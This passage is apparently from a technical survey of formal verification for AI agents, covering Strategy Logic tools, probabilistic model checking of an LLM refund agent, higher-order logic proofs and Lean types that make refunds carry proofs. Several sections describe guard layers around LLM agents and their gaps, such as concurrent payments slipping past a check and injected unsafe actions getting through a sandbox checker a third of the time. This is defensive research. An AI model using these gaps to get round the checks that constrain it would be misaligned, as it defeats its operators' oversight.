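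Mogavero and colleagues proved that model checking for Strategy Logic is decidable. It takes time polynomial in the size of the model but non-elementary in the length of the formula, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2 to the power 2 to the power n, bounds the time for all formulas. The time grows this fast because eliminating quantifiers repeatedly makes the automaton exponentially larger. The complexity falls to that of ATL\* if each formula has a single temporal goal after its quantifiers and bindings, as in both examples here. In this restricted logic, the action a strategy prescribes after one history never needs to depend on what other strategies would prescribe after different histories.

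### Tools and measurements

MCMAS, the best-known model checker for these logics, handles ATL, and later extensions handle versions of Strategy Logic. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents the first tool built specifically for ATL\*. For finite runs, the tool combines the game with an automaton for the temporal goal and applies the kind of fixpoint computation used in the refund game. For infinite runs, it translates the problem into a parity game, a two-player game on a graph with numbered nodes in which the numbers visited infinitely often determine the winner.

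They compared it with an extension of MCMAS on a scheduling problem in which several processes compete for one resource and each must be able to guarantee that it does not wait forever. With two processes, the MCMAS extension took 0.15 seconds and the new tool took 0.94. With six processes, which give only 257 states, the MCMAS extension took about 17 hours (60,851 seconds) and the new tool took 21 seconds. On another benchmark with finite runs, the new tool checked over 3 million states in less than an hour and a half. Long formulas were harder, and when the goal had 19 nested parts, every available program for translating it into an automaton ran out of resources.

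Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also modelled a network of five servers with one attacker and two defenders who share a budget. They searched for the smallest budget with which the defenders can guarantee that a particular server is clean at the end. It was 10, 12 or 14 units, depending on the rule for when defenders may react. The defenders should have imperfect information, knowing only what their monitoring shows, but the problem is then undecidable if they also have perfect recall. In the model they instead have full information, and the rules forbid reactions that their monitoring would not justify.

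Another approach is to look only for simple strategies, called natural strategies. Each is an ordered list of rules, with a condition and an action per rule and a total length of at most k. For the refund agent that sees the total, "if 40 has been paid, wait; otherwise pay" is enough. The number of candidate lists still grows exponentially with k, so tools that try them all soon fail. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026), an LLM proposes a strategy and the model checker VITAMIN accepts or rejects it. This system handled 50 states in about 200 seconds, while NatSTV, an older exhaustive tool, timed out at 14.

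Of 1,411 test cases, the system got 92% right. In 41 cases the LLM proposed a strategy that VITAMIN rejected, and in 72 it found none although one might exist. The errors never led to a false guarantee, because the system accepts a strategy only after VITAMIN verifies it. But the LLM's failure to find a strategy does not prove that none exists, whereas an exhaustive search can prove this if it finishes.

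### Agents that choose at random

The strategies so far are deterministic, whereas an LLM usually samples its output, so the same transcript can lead to different actions. The simplest model of such behaviour is a Markov chain, which gives each state a probability for every possible next state. Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces A and E with probability bounds. P≥q [ψ] is true in a state if a run from that state satisfies ψ with probability at least q, and P≤q [ψ] is the corresponding upper bound. Temporal operators can also have deadlines. For example, P≥0.98 [F≤10 answered] requires an answer within ten steps with a probability of at least 98%.

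Suppose an LLM refund agent asks the customer to confirm 40 dollars, and the reply is clear 60% of the time and vague 40% of the time. After a vague reply, the agent treats it as a confirmation with probability 0.05, refuses with probability 0.20 and asks again with probability 0.75. These invented figures give the following chain:

| What happens in *waiting* | Probability | Next state |
|---|---|---|
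| The customer clearly confirms and the agent pays. | 0.60 | *paid* |
| The agent mistakes a vague reply for a confirmation and pays. | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 | *wrong* |
| The agent refuses after a vague reply. | 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 | *refused* |
| The agent asks again after a vague reply. | 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 | *waiting* |

Let x be the probability of ever reaching *wrong* from *waiting*, which would violate property C. The agent can get there immediately, with probability 0.02, or return to *waiting* and face the same chances again:

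x = 0.02 + 0.30x, so x = 0.02 / 0.70 ≈ 0.029

P≤0.03 [F wrong] is true, and P≤0.02 [F wrong] is false. If a hundred requests are independent and each has probability x of a wrong payment, the probability of at least one wrong payment is 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰⁰, or about 94%.

We learn much less about this agent from a yes-or-no property. EF wrong is true, but it would also be true if the agent misread one reply in a billion. Unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, an LLM gives every token some probability, so almost any tool call is possible in principle. Property D has the opposite problem, since AF answered is false because on one run the customer is vague forever and the agent keeps asking. That run has probability 0, so P≥1 [F answered] is true. Yes-or-no properties are still useful for the software around the model, because a check that blocks a payment makes its probability exactly 0.

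The chain assumes an average customer. A Markov decision process (MDP) also allows choices. In each state someone picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next states. If the customer chooses how to reply, one who is always vague gets a wrong payment with probability y, where y = 0.05 + 0.75y, so y = 0.2. This is the highest probability any customer can achieve, seven times the average.

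Someone also has to supply the probabilities. *ProbGuard* (2025) estimates them from recorded behaviour. It reduces each moment of an agent's run to the facts that matter for a given property, counts how often one combination of facts follows another, and samples more runs until the estimates are probably close to the true values. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies PCTL to the text an LLM generates. The LLM computes a probability for each next token, so those probabilities don't need to be estimated, but the probabilities of the customer's replies still do.

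Small errors in the estimated probabilities matter when the event is rare. If the probability of a wrong payment at each step is 0.03 instead of 0.02, and the probability of a clear confirmation is 0.59, x rises from 2.9% to 4.3%. Even 3,000 sampled conversations without a wrong payment show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in a thousand. The chain has the same probabilities at every visit to *waiting*, but an LLM reads the whole transcript and might be more likely to misread a third vague reply than a first. The estimates may no longer apply once the shop changes the model or its instructions.

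### Theorems about every decision process

A probabilistic model checker calculates numbers for one MDP at a time. Researchers have also used proof assistants to prove general theorems about MDPs. In that theory, each action earns a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy specifies which action to take, and its value is the total discounted reward it earns on average. The central tool is the Bellman operator T, which takes an estimate V of the value of each state and improves it by looking one step ahead:

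(TV)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s,a,s′) V(s′) ]

Here P(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum covers all next states. Value iteration applies T repeatedly. The customer's best chance of a wrong payment can be calculated in the same way, by starting with y = 0 and repeatedly replacing y with 0.05 + 0.75y, which gives 0.05, 0.0875, 0.1156 and so on. Each step reduces the distance to 0.2 by a quarter, because the 0.75 chance that the conversation continues acts as a discount factor.

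Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020), in *CertRL*, proved in Rocq that this kind of convergence always occurs. Their library contains three main results:

- Value iteration converges to the values of an optimal policy.
- Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, converges to an optimal policy.
- For a process that lasts n steps, applying the Bellman operator step by step gives the optimal value.

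The first two results compare only stationary policies, which always take the same action in the same state. *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (Vajjha, 2022) explains that a rule called contraction coinduction shortens the proofs. T brings any two estimates closer together, so it has exactly one fixpoint. To prove that the fixpoint has a suitable property, it is enough to find one estimate with the property and show that T preserves the property. This replaces repeated arguments about limits with something close to ordinary induction.

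In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Schäffeler and Abdulaziz used Isabelle/HOL to verify algorithms that can be exported as executable code, so a user can run the program that the proof is about. They also proved that a stationary policy can be optimal even among policies that use memory or chance. This result applies only to an agent that sees the full state, unlike the refund agent, which needed memory because it could not see the total.

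These algorithms store a value for every state, which is impossible for twenty orders with 3.7 × 10¹⁵ combined states. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2024) uses factored MDPs, which describe a state by the values of several variables, much like the compact inputs that He and colleagues studied. The algorithm approximates the value of a state by a weighted sum of simple functions, each depending on only a few variables. It finds good weights by solving linear programs, and a verified checker can confirm that a solution is correct even if unverified software produced it.

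## Higher-order logic: proofs about all programs and all policies

The theorems about Markov decision processes cover every policy, and property F covers every program. A policy is a function from states to actions, so such theorems need a logic that quantifies over functions. For example, *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) proves that every finite MDP with a discount factor has a policy p that is at least as good as any policy q in every state s:

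∃p ∀q ∀s value(q,s) ≤ value(p,s)

### Types, functions and predicates

Simple type theory, the standard form of higher-order logic (HOL), gives every expression a type. It starts with a few basic types, such as truth values (bool) and individuals. If α and β are types, then α → β is the type of functions from α to β. In the shop, price has type order → number. A predicate is a function that returns a truth value, so "has a refund" has type order → bool.

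The symbol λ builds functions out of expressions. For example, λo. price(o) ≤ 50 is the function that takes an order o and returns "true" if its price is at most 50 dollars. Applying it to o1 gives price(o1) ≤ 50. Quantifiers can range over any type, and we can use them to define notions that are basic in first-order logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Church's Type Theory* (2006) gives the example of equality: a = b can abbreviate ∀P (P(a) → P(b)), which means that b has every property that a has.

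The types also prevent Russell's paradox. Without them, we could define R as λx. ¬x(x), the property of not applying to itself, and R(R) would be true if and only if it were false. In simple type theory, x(x) is not an expression, because x would need both type α and type α → bool.

### Property F: every program that uses the check

To state F, let a history h be a finite list of events, and let total(h,o) be the sum of the refunds on o in h. A program p takes a history and an event, and p(h,e) is true if p might do e right after h. A program that chooses at random, such as an LLM agent, may have several possible next events.

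Let ok(h,e) be true if e is not a refund, or if e is refund(o,x), h contains confirm(o,x), and total(h,o) + x ≤ price(o). This is the shop's check. A program is guarded if it does only what the check allows:

Guarded(p) ≡ ∀h ∀e (p(h,e) → ok(h,e))

We also need the histories that can occur when p runs and customers make requests and confirmations whenever they like. Write [] for the empty history, g·e for the history g followed by e, and Customer(e) for "e is a request or a confirmation". Then:

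Run(p,h) ≡ ∀Q [Q([]) ∧ ∀g ∀e (Q(g) ∧ (Customer(e) ∨ p(g,e)) → Q(g·e)) → Q(h)]

In words, h can occur if it has every property Q that the empty history has and that each possible next event preserves. Property F is then a single sentence:

∀p (Guarded(p) → ∀h (Run(p,h) → ∀o total(h,o) ≤ price(o)))

The proof takes any guarded p and lets Q be the property λh. ∀o total(h,o) ≤ price(o).

1. In the empty history every total is 0, so Q([]) holds.
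2. Suppose Q(g) holds and e happens next. If e is not a refund, no total changes. If e is refund(o,x), it came from the program, since customers cannot issue refunds. The program is guarded, so total(g,o) + x ≤ price(o), and the totals on other orders stay the same. So Q(g·e) holds.
3. By the definition of Run, Q holds for every history that can occur.

The quantifier over programs is new. The proof uses only the fact that p is guarded, so nobody has to write p down or understand how it works. The variable p even ranges over functions that no computer can calculate.

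We can also replace the price limit and the check with variables. Let I be any property of histories and c any check that allows all customer events. If I holds for [] and every event that passes c preserves I, then I holds in every run of every program guarded by c. The proof has the same three steps, and F is one instance of this result.

Recent work on LLM agents contains theorems of this form. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes an architecture in which agents can only propose changes, and a central component accepts those that preserve the declared invariants. Sterling uses a typed λ-calculus to prove that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose, even if an attacker controls them. The central component is needed because agents that each see only their own part of the state can together break an invariant. In Sterling's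 example, two such agents share a budget of $100,000 and exceed it when one spends $45,000 and the other $60,000 at the same moment.

Property F has the same weakness. In our definition of Run, events happen one at a time and the check uses the whole history. If two copies of the payment tool each read a total of 0 and then each pay 40 dollars on o1, no history in the model describes what happened.

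*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes an assumption of this kind explicit. It requires isolation, meaning that an agent can affect the system only through a gateway called the Airlock. Any established conclusion about a tool's effects then applies to every agent, "adversarial or not", so a company can change the agent without a new argument about each tool. The conclusion still depends on the tool, the computer it runs on and any outside services.

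### Property E: counting in a proof

No LTL formula can state E for unlimited refunds, because a finite automaton cannot count without limit. In HOL we can define counters as recursive functions on histories. Let refunds(h) and confirmations(h) be the numbers of those events in h, and define the number of unused confirmations as follows:

- unused([]) = 0
- unused(h·confirm(o,x)) = unused(h) + 1
- unused(h·refund(o,x)) = unused(h) − 1
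- unused(h·e) = unused(h) for any other event e

The stricter check is the shop's check plus the condition that unused(h) ≥ 1 before a refund. Property E then says that refunds(h) ≤ confirmations(h) in every run of every program guarded by this check. To prove it, apply the general theorem with I as the property

λh. refunds(h) + unused(h) = confirmations(h)

For the empty history, the equation is 0 + 0 = 0. A confirmation adds 1 to both sides. A refund adds 1 to the refunds and takes 1 from the unused confirmations. Other events change nothing. Since unused(h) is never negative, E follows.

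The step for refunds needs the stricter check. In Isabelle/HOL, subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so 0 − 1 = 0. A refund with no unused confirmations would therefore raise the left side by 1 and break the equation.

A counter is enough for E, but a refund agent that keeps only a counter can become unable to pay a refund the customer confirmed. Suppose the customer confirms 20 dollars on o1 and the agent pays it. The customer then confirms 30 dollars on o2, but the agent pays another 20 on o1. The counter and the shop's rule allow this second payment, but it uses up the confirmation for o2, so the agent can no longer pay the 30 dollars. The agent can avoid this problem by keeping a list of unused confirmations, each with its order and amount.

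### Standard and Henkin semantics

So far, "for every property" has meant every property whatsoever. This is the standard semantics, in which the type α → β contains all functions from α to β. In 1950 Leon Henkin proposed a more permissive semantics, whose models may leave out many of these functions as long as every expression of the language still has a value. He proved that a sentence is provable if and only if it is true in all of these models, now called Henkin models.

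Standard semantics has no such completeness theorem, even for second-order logic:

1. Let N be the conjunction of the second-order Peano axioms, including those for addition and multiplication. Under standard semantics, every model of N is a copy of the natural numbers.
2. So a sentence φ of arithmetic is true exactly if N → φ is true in all standard models.
3. Suppose that some sound proof system could derive every sentence true in all standard models, and that a computer could check its proofs. A program could then list its theorems and wait until either N → φ or N → ¬φ appeared. One of them always would.
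4. This program would decide every question of arithmetic. But "computer program k never halts" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, and Turing proved that no algorithm decides such questions. So the proof system cannot exist.

A computer can list the theorems of higher-order logic, although people sometimes take this result to mean that it cannot. The result is about the truths of standard second-order logic, not about theorems. A proof is a finite string of symbols that a computer can check, so a program can go through all strings in order of length and print the last line of each one that is a proof. This works for first-order logic, second-order logic and HOL.

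The choice of semantics does not affect the proofs of E and F, because a theorem of HOL is true in Henkin models as well as in standard ones. This holds even though some histories in a Henkin model may have infinitely many events, since the model can leave out the property of being finitely long. The standard semantics makes more sentences true, but these have no proof.

### Where the extra proving power comes from

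The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) explains that second-order logic with models like Henkin's can be read as first-order logic with several sorts of objects, such as individuals, properties and functions. If HOL proves more than a typical first-order theory, the difference must therefore come from its axioms about these objects, and most of it comes from two kinds of axiom.

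Axioms of comprehension state which properties exist. For each formula φ(x) that does not mention R, there is a property R that is true of exactly the things that satisfy φ:

∃R ∀x (R(x) ≡ φ(x))

In simple type theory, these axioms are unnecessary because the term λx. φ(x) already names the property that φ defines. The formula φ may quantify over all properties, as the definition of Run does. To use the definition of Run, the proof of F needed the property λh. ∀o total(h,o) ≤ price(o).

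An axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many individuals. The other axioms of simple type theory are true in a model with a single individual. Every type in that model is finite, so none can contain all the natural numbers or histories of every length.

With both kinds of axiom, HOL can prove sentences of arithmetic that first-order Peano arithmetic cannot, such as the sentence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The usual axioms of set theory, which are first-order, prove still more, because how much a system can prove depends on what its axioms imply exists, whatever the order of its logic.

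Comprehension can also make proofs shorter. George Boolos gave an extreme example in 1987, with a function f on the positive whole numbers:

- f(n,1) = 2
- f(1,x+1) = f(1,x) + 2
- f(n+1,x+1) = f(n, f(n+1,x))

Suppose that 1 has property D, and that x + 1 has D whenever x does. Then f(5,5) has D, where f is a function that grows very fast. First-order logic can derive this, but only with a proof far too long to write down. Even f(4,4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. A second-order proof takes about a page. It uses comprehension to define the set of numbers that belong to every set containing 1 and closed under adding 1, then shows that f of any two members of this set is also a member. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave this problem to automatic provers for higher-order logic. Once people had supplied suitable shorthand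 definitions, the provers found the short proof and the lemmas it needed.

### Deep and shallow embeddings

The refund program was a function in HOL. To verify an agent written in an existing language, one must first define that language, and often a logic for its properties, inside HOL. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) compares the two main ways to do this, using the modal operator □ ("necessarily").

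In a shallow embedding, a formula is a predicate on possible worlds, and □ is a function that turns one such predicate into another:

□φ := λw. ∀v (R(w,v) → φ(v))

Here R(w,v) means that v is possible from w. If the worlds are positions in a run and R is ≤, then □ is LTL's "always". In a deep embedding, formulas are data. One declares a datatype with a constructor for each connective, and then a function that gives formulas their meaning. Its clause for □ is

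eval(Box φ, w) = ∀v (R(w,v) → eval(φ,v))

Shallow embeddings are shorter, and automatic provers can work on the formulas directly. However, two formulas with the same meaning are then equal in HOL. For example, φ ∧ ψ and ψ ∧ φ are the same predicate, so no function in HOL can return the first symbol of a formula. A deep embedding treats the two formulas as distinct and allows proofs by induction on the structure of formulas.

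The two styles should agree on which formulas are valid. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) links them so that Isabelle/HOL can prove their agreement automatically for propositional modal logic, and *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) extends the method to formulas with quantifiers.

### CASLve: the situation calculus in PVS

The Cognitive Agents Specification Language (CASL) combines a situation calculus theory of actions, knowledge and goals with ConGolog programs. *The Cognitive Agents Specification Language and Verification Environment for Multiagent Systems* (Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, 2002) presents CASLve, a verification environment for CASL built in the proof assistant PVS.

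They declare situations as a datatype, in which a situation is either initial or has the form do(a,s). There can be many initial situations because an agent may not know how things started. PVS automatically generates a theory for every datatype, and they use this one to derive both the induction axiom for situations and the axiom that different histories are different situations. The only basic axiom they had to add was that S0 is initial.

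Formulas are predicates on situations, as in a shallow embedding. This helps with knowledge, since "the agent knows that φ" takes a formula as an argument. In first-order logic, one would have to encode formulas as terms and write a long list of axioms about substitution. In PVS, "the agent knows at the start that it can pay 40 dollars within the price of o1" is

Know(agent, λs. refunded(o1,s) + 40 ≤ price(o1), S0)

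Programs are a datatype, as in a deep embedding, because the definition of ConGolog's steps quantifies over programs. Most constructs were easy to represent. The exception was πx.δ, which picks some x and runs δ with it. Here δ contains a variable, and to avoid axioms for variables, Shapiro and his coauthors represent δ as a function from objects to programs. For example, "pick an amount and refund it" becomes pick(number, λx. refund(o1,x)).

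This caused a problem when they tried to prove that all bounded-loop programs terminate. A program has only bounded loops if it contains no while loop and no δ*, although it may go through the items of a finite list. But PVS accepts any function from objects to programs, including

f(i) = "a repeated i times"

The program pick(number, f) contains no while loop and no δ*, so it counts as bounded. Yet if a sends a reminder email, the program can send any number of them. Each run stops because it picks one particular number, but the planned proof needed a limit set in advance that covers all runs, and there is none.

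The repair was to admit only functions whose results all have the same structure. Two programs are congruent if they have the same outermost construct and their corresponding parts are congruent. Two for-loops must also have lists of equal length. The programs refund(o1,10) and refund(o1,20) are congruent because both are single actions. But f(1) is a single action and f(2) is a sequence, so the restriction excludes f. Shapiro and colleagues proved that a program that meets this condition still meets it after every step.

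They could then give each bounded program a length, the largest number of actions and tests in any run:

| Program | Length |
|---|---|
| The empty program | 0 |
| One action or one test | 1 |
| Two programs in sequence or side by side | The sum of their lengths |
| A choice between programs, or if-then-else | The larger of the two lengths |
| πx.δ | The length of δ for any x |
| A for-loop | The length of the list times the length of the body |

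For the refund agent, answer(o) has length 1, because it makes either one refund or one refusal. A for-loop that runs answer(o) on twenty orders has length 20. Every step shortens the program, and a program of length 0 cannot take a step, so no run is infinite. We prove that every step shortens the program by induction, with one case per construct. For example, a test has length 1, and its only step leads to the empty program.

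The theorem does not cover the refund agent that waits for requests, because the agent waits using an interrupt, which ConGolog defines with a while loop. Shapiro and his coauthors met the same limit in their meeting-scheduling system, where the agents that organize meetings are bounded but the personal agents that answer them are not. The whole system should still terminate if its clock has a time limit, because each personal agent makes only finite replies to the organizers, but they left that proof for later. Jensen and colleagues criticized this line of work for staying mostly with specifications and so not connecting well with the languages people use to program agents.

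### GOAL: an agent language in Isabelle/HOL

Jensen and his coauthors chose such a language, GOAL, in which an agent selects actions based on its beliefs and goals. Their first formalization in Isabelle/HOL had about 400 lines. Jensen's *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* extended it into a complete verification framework of about 2,400 lines. The formulas are deeply embedded, and Isabelle checks that each set of proof rules is sound. The framework has three main layers.

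The semantics describes an agent's mental state as a list of beliefs and a list of goals, all in propositional logic. The beliefs must be consistent, and each goal must be achievable and not already believed true. Jensen's *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL* proves by counterexample that an agent can have the goals φ and ψ without having the goal φ ∧ ψ. Actions are conditional on the agent's mental state. Runs are infinite and fair, which means that every action is always eventually selected again. If the selected action is impossible, nothing changes.

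The next layer is a Hoare logic. A Hoare triple {φ} a {ψ} means that if φ is true before the agent's turn to do a, then ψ is true afterwards. The user must write triples for what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged, which brings back the frame axioms that Reiter eliminated. The user must also prove that some way of updating beliefs satisfies all the triples, because proofs based on contradictory triples would be worthless.

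The top layer is a temporal logic whose proofs reduce to Hoare triples. "φ unless ψ" means that once φ is true, it stays true at least until ψ becomes true. An agent satisfies this if and only if every action b satisfies {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {φ ∨ ψ}. If at least one action also satisfies {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {ψ}, fairness guarantees that ψ eventually follows φ. Linking several such results can prove that an agent reaches a distant goal.

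Property D for o1 would be easy to prove in this way. Let φ be "the agent believes a request is open" and ψ its negation. The condition on every action is trivial, because φ ∨ ψ is always true. The only other condition to prove is that refusing closes the request. Fairness then ensures that the agent eventually gets a turn to refuse. For an LLM agent, fairness is guaranteed only if the surrounding software enforces it.

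Jensen's own example is an agent that goes to a room, moves next to a block, picks it up, returns and puts it down. In each state, only one of its five actions is possible, so the proof is a chain of five steps. The proof is still about 1,100 lines long and takes about a minute to load in Isabelle. The theorem is that the agent will eventually believe it has collected the block. Like the AJPF results, it covers the agent's beliefs and not the world.

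Jensen acknowledges that the proofs can be tedious and that Isabelle's automation is not suited to them without further work. The framework also handles only a single agent and assumes that only its own actions change its mental state. A customer's request would therefore have to count as one of the agent's actions, and fairness would then require the customer to keep asking. Although Isabelle/HOL can quantify over orders, amounts and programs, the beliefs and goals inside the framework are propositional. A GOAL refund agent could have separate beliefs about o1 and o2, but could not have a single belief about every order.

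## Dependent type theory: agents whose actions carry proofs

In higher-order logic, a refund program p is separate from the proof of Guarded(p), the statement that p obeys the shop's check. Someone can therefore define an unguarded program and never attempt the proof. In dependent type theory, the type of a refund can include the two conditions of the shop's rule. A program that tries to pay without proofs of both conditions then fails to compile.

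### Types that depend on values

A dependent type can mention values, whereas a type in simple type theory, such as order → number, mentions only other types. For every number n, Lean has a type Fin n of the natural numbers below n. If a customer has five orders, numbered from 0, a function that picks one can have the return type Fin 5, and Lean rejects any version that might return 5 or more. The return type can also depend on the argument, as in (n : Nat) → Fin (n + 1), the type of functions that take a number n and return a number no greater than n.

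Dependent types can express propositions too. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, each proposition is a type, and its proofs are the values of that type:

| Proposition | What a proof of it is |
|---|---|
| A ∧ B | A pair of a proof of A and a proof of B |
| A → B | A function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| ∀x P(x) | A function that takes any x to a proof of P(x) |
| ∃x P(x) | Some x together with a proof of P(x) |
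| False | Nothing, because this type is empty |

Checking a proof therefore means checking the type of a value. The type 40 ≤ 50 has a value, and the type 80 ≤ 50 is empty.

### A refund with its proofs inside

In the following Lean definitions, orders are numbers and a history is a list with the newest event first.

```lean
inductive Event where
  | request (o : Nat)
  | confirm (o x : Nat)
  | refund (o x : Nat)
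  | refuse (o : Nat)
  deriving DecidableEq

def total (o : Nat) : List Event → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | .refund p x :: h => total o h + (if p = o then x else 0)
  | _ :: h => total o h

structure Refund (price : Nat → Nat) (h : List Event) where
  order : Nat
  amount : Nat
  confirmed : Event.confirm order amount ∈ h
  fits : total order h + amount ≤ price order
```

A value of type Refund price h has four parts. The order and the amount are ordinary data, while "confirmed" and "fits" are proofs. Suppose order 1 costs 50 dollars, and h contains a request and a confirmation of 40. We can build a refund of 40 because both propositions have proofs. After the payment, the history is a longer list h′, and a second refund of 40 would need a value of the type 40 + 40 ≤ 50, which is empty. The old refund cannot be reused because its type is Refund price h, not Refund price h′.

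To state property B, we also need to define which histories the shop's rule permits:

```lean
inductive Permitted (price : Nat → Nat) : List Event → Prop where
  | start : Permitted price []
  | request : ∀ h o, Permitted price h → Permitted price (.request o :: h)
  | confirm : ∀ h o x, Permitted price h → Permitted price (.confirm o x :: h)
  | refuse : ∀ h o, Permitted price h → Permitted price (.refuse o :: h)
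  | refund : ∀ h (r : Refund price h), Permitted price h →
      Permitted price (.refund r.order r.amount :: h)
```

Property B is then the type

∀ h, Permitted price h → ∀ o, total o h ≤ price o

and a proof of B is a recursive function of this type, with one case for each way to permit a history. It follows the earlier induction, and a recursive call on the shorter history takes the place of the induction hypothesis. The difference is in the case of a refund r on o. The new total is total o h + r.amount, and the proof that this is at most price o is r.fits, which the refund already contains.

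### What the program still has to check

Nobody can prove in advance that an LLM will name a suitable amount, so the program has to test the amount when it arrives:

```lean
def check (price : Nat → Nat) (h : List Event) (o x : Nat) :
    Option (Refund price h) :=
  if c : Event.confirm o x ∈ h then
    if f : total o h + x ≤ price o then some ⟨o, x, c, f⟩ else none
  else none
```

If a test succeeds, c or f becomes a proof of the tested condition. The function performs the same two tests as the shop's check, but it returns the proofs along with the answer. Later code can rely on them without testing again. Lean removes the proofs when it compiles the program, so they take no time or memory at run time.

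The LLM can choose o and x in any way. If the payment tool accepts only values of type Refund price h, where h is the current history, every program that pays through it satisfies B. This is property F, except that type checking replaces the hypothesis Guarded(p).

The types do not guarantee that h is what really happened. Lean also lets a program use a value more than once, so a faulty program could send the same refund to the bank twice but record only one payment.

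*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that brings outside information into proofs by turning tool results into Lean axioms. The software around the LLM writes each axiom only after a tool call has succeeded and its result has been recorded. Lean then checks whether the conclusion follows from these axioms. If the shop's database has the wrong price, a proof can therefore pass Lean's check even though the refund is too large.

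Whoever writes the types may also leave out a condition. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested agent actions in a file-system sandbox, using Lean to check their preconditions and postconditions. The checks blocked 67% of the unsafe actions he injected, short of the 95% target he had set in advance, and blocked no harmless actions. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. He logged the attacks that got through the checks, which made it possible to identify the conditions that needed extending.

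### Programs that must stop and agents that don't

In dependent type theory a program can also serve as a proof, so the language has to restrict recursion. Suppose Lean allowed this definition:

```lean
def free : 80 ≤ 50 := free
```

If an infinite loop were accepted as a proof, an agent with a 50-dollar limit could use one as its proof that 80 ≤ 50 and pay 40 dollars twice. The loop would have the right type, even though running it would never produce anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* explains that an infinite loop could have the type Empty, from which every theorem follows.

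Lean accepts a recursive function if each recursive call takes a smaller part of the function's argument, as when "total" moves from a list to its tail. Otherwise Lean requires a proof that some quantity decreases with every call, and it tries to find one automatically. Whether it succeeds can depend on small details. In one of the Reference's examples, Lean accepts a countdown function that tests n = 0 but rejects a version with the Boolean test n == 0.

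A refund agent that waits for customers should never finish. In Lean, a programmer can mark its main loop as "partial", and the compiled program runs normally. But Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, treats a partial function as an opaque constant, so almost nothing about the loop is provable. The programmer can instead limit the number of steps, as in *λ_A* (2026), a typed λ-calculus for LLM agents. *λ_A* also has types of the form {x : τ | P(x)}, whose values must satisfy the condition P, much like Refund.

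Coinductive types avoid the limit because their values can go on forever, whereas a value of an inductive type, such as a list, takes finitely many steps to build. A function that produces a coinductive value need not terminate, but it must produce each piece of its output after finitely many steps.

Xia, Zakowski and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction Trees*, used this idea in Rocq to represent programs that interact with their surroundings. An interaction tree has three kinds of node:

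- Ret r stops with the result r.
- Tau t takes a silent internal step and continues as t.
- Vis e k performs the event e, receives an answer a from the environment, and continues as k(a).

The type of the answer depends on the event. For instance, reading input returns a number, while writing output returns nothing informative. In simplified notation, a refund agent could be the following tree:

```
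agent h =
  Vis receive (λ m.
  Vis (askModel (m :: h)) (λ (o, x).
    match check price (m :: h) o x with
    | some r => Vis (pay r)    (λ _. agent (refund o x :: m :: h))
    | none   => Vis (refuse o) (λ _. agent (refuse o :: m :: h))))
```

Here m is a request or confirmation from the customer. Asking the LLM is also an event, so the tree has a branch for every order and amount that the LLM might name, and a theorem about the tree covers them all. Since "pay" takes a Refund, property B holds on every branch. Property D fails on some branches, because if a customer asks about order 1 and the LLM keeps naming order 2, the request on order 1 stays open forever.

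In *Compositional Temporal Specifications for Interaction Trees*, Yang, Yin and Chen (2026) added a language for such properties, including the operators of LTL, and verified the framework in Rocq. A tree satisfies a specification if all its observable runs do. Requirements that depend on earlier events, such as "the program eventually frees every block of memory it allocates", are hard to express in the basic language. Yang, Yin and Chen therefore use generators, functions that take an event and its answer and return a requirement on the rest of the run. For the refund agent, a generator could turn each request(o) into "eventually a refund on o or refuse(o)", which would state D for any number of orders.

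Lean is less convenient for this kind of work. It has built-in coinductive predicates, but it did not natively support coinductive data as of 2025, according to Henrik Böving's reply to a question on the Lean forum (Hyun, 2025, *Coinduction in mathlib4?*). *Coinductive* (Reservoir, 2026), a Lean package first released in March 2026, encodes such data by representing an infinite object as a sequence of finite approximations that agree with one another. It defines interaction trees on top of this encoding. Its Reservoir page describes it as incomplete and in early development.

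### Two designs that put types or proofs around an LLM

In the architecture that Sterling describes, agents propose changes to shared state and a central component accepts or rejects them. The guarantee relies both on type rules, which ensure that only the central component can change the state, and on that component testing the declared invariants at run time before each change. Sterling's theorem assumes that the program is well typed and that the invariants hold at the start.

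One domain is billing for drug tests in Arizona. A patient who has been abstinent for over 90 days may have three detailed tests in 90 days. One such patient has a detailed test on March 23 and a positive screening on March 26, which resets the limit to one detailed test in seven days, so the insurer will not pay for another that day. A billing agent that still relies on the old status would approve it, but the central component has the current status. Sterling leaves progress properties to later work.

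Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, proposes requiring a proof for every action of a financial agent. A compliance officer writes a rule such as "do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital", and the AI system Aristotle translates it into Lean. When the agent proposes a trade, the software generates the claim that the trade satisfies the rules, and the trade goes through only if that claim is proved in Lean.

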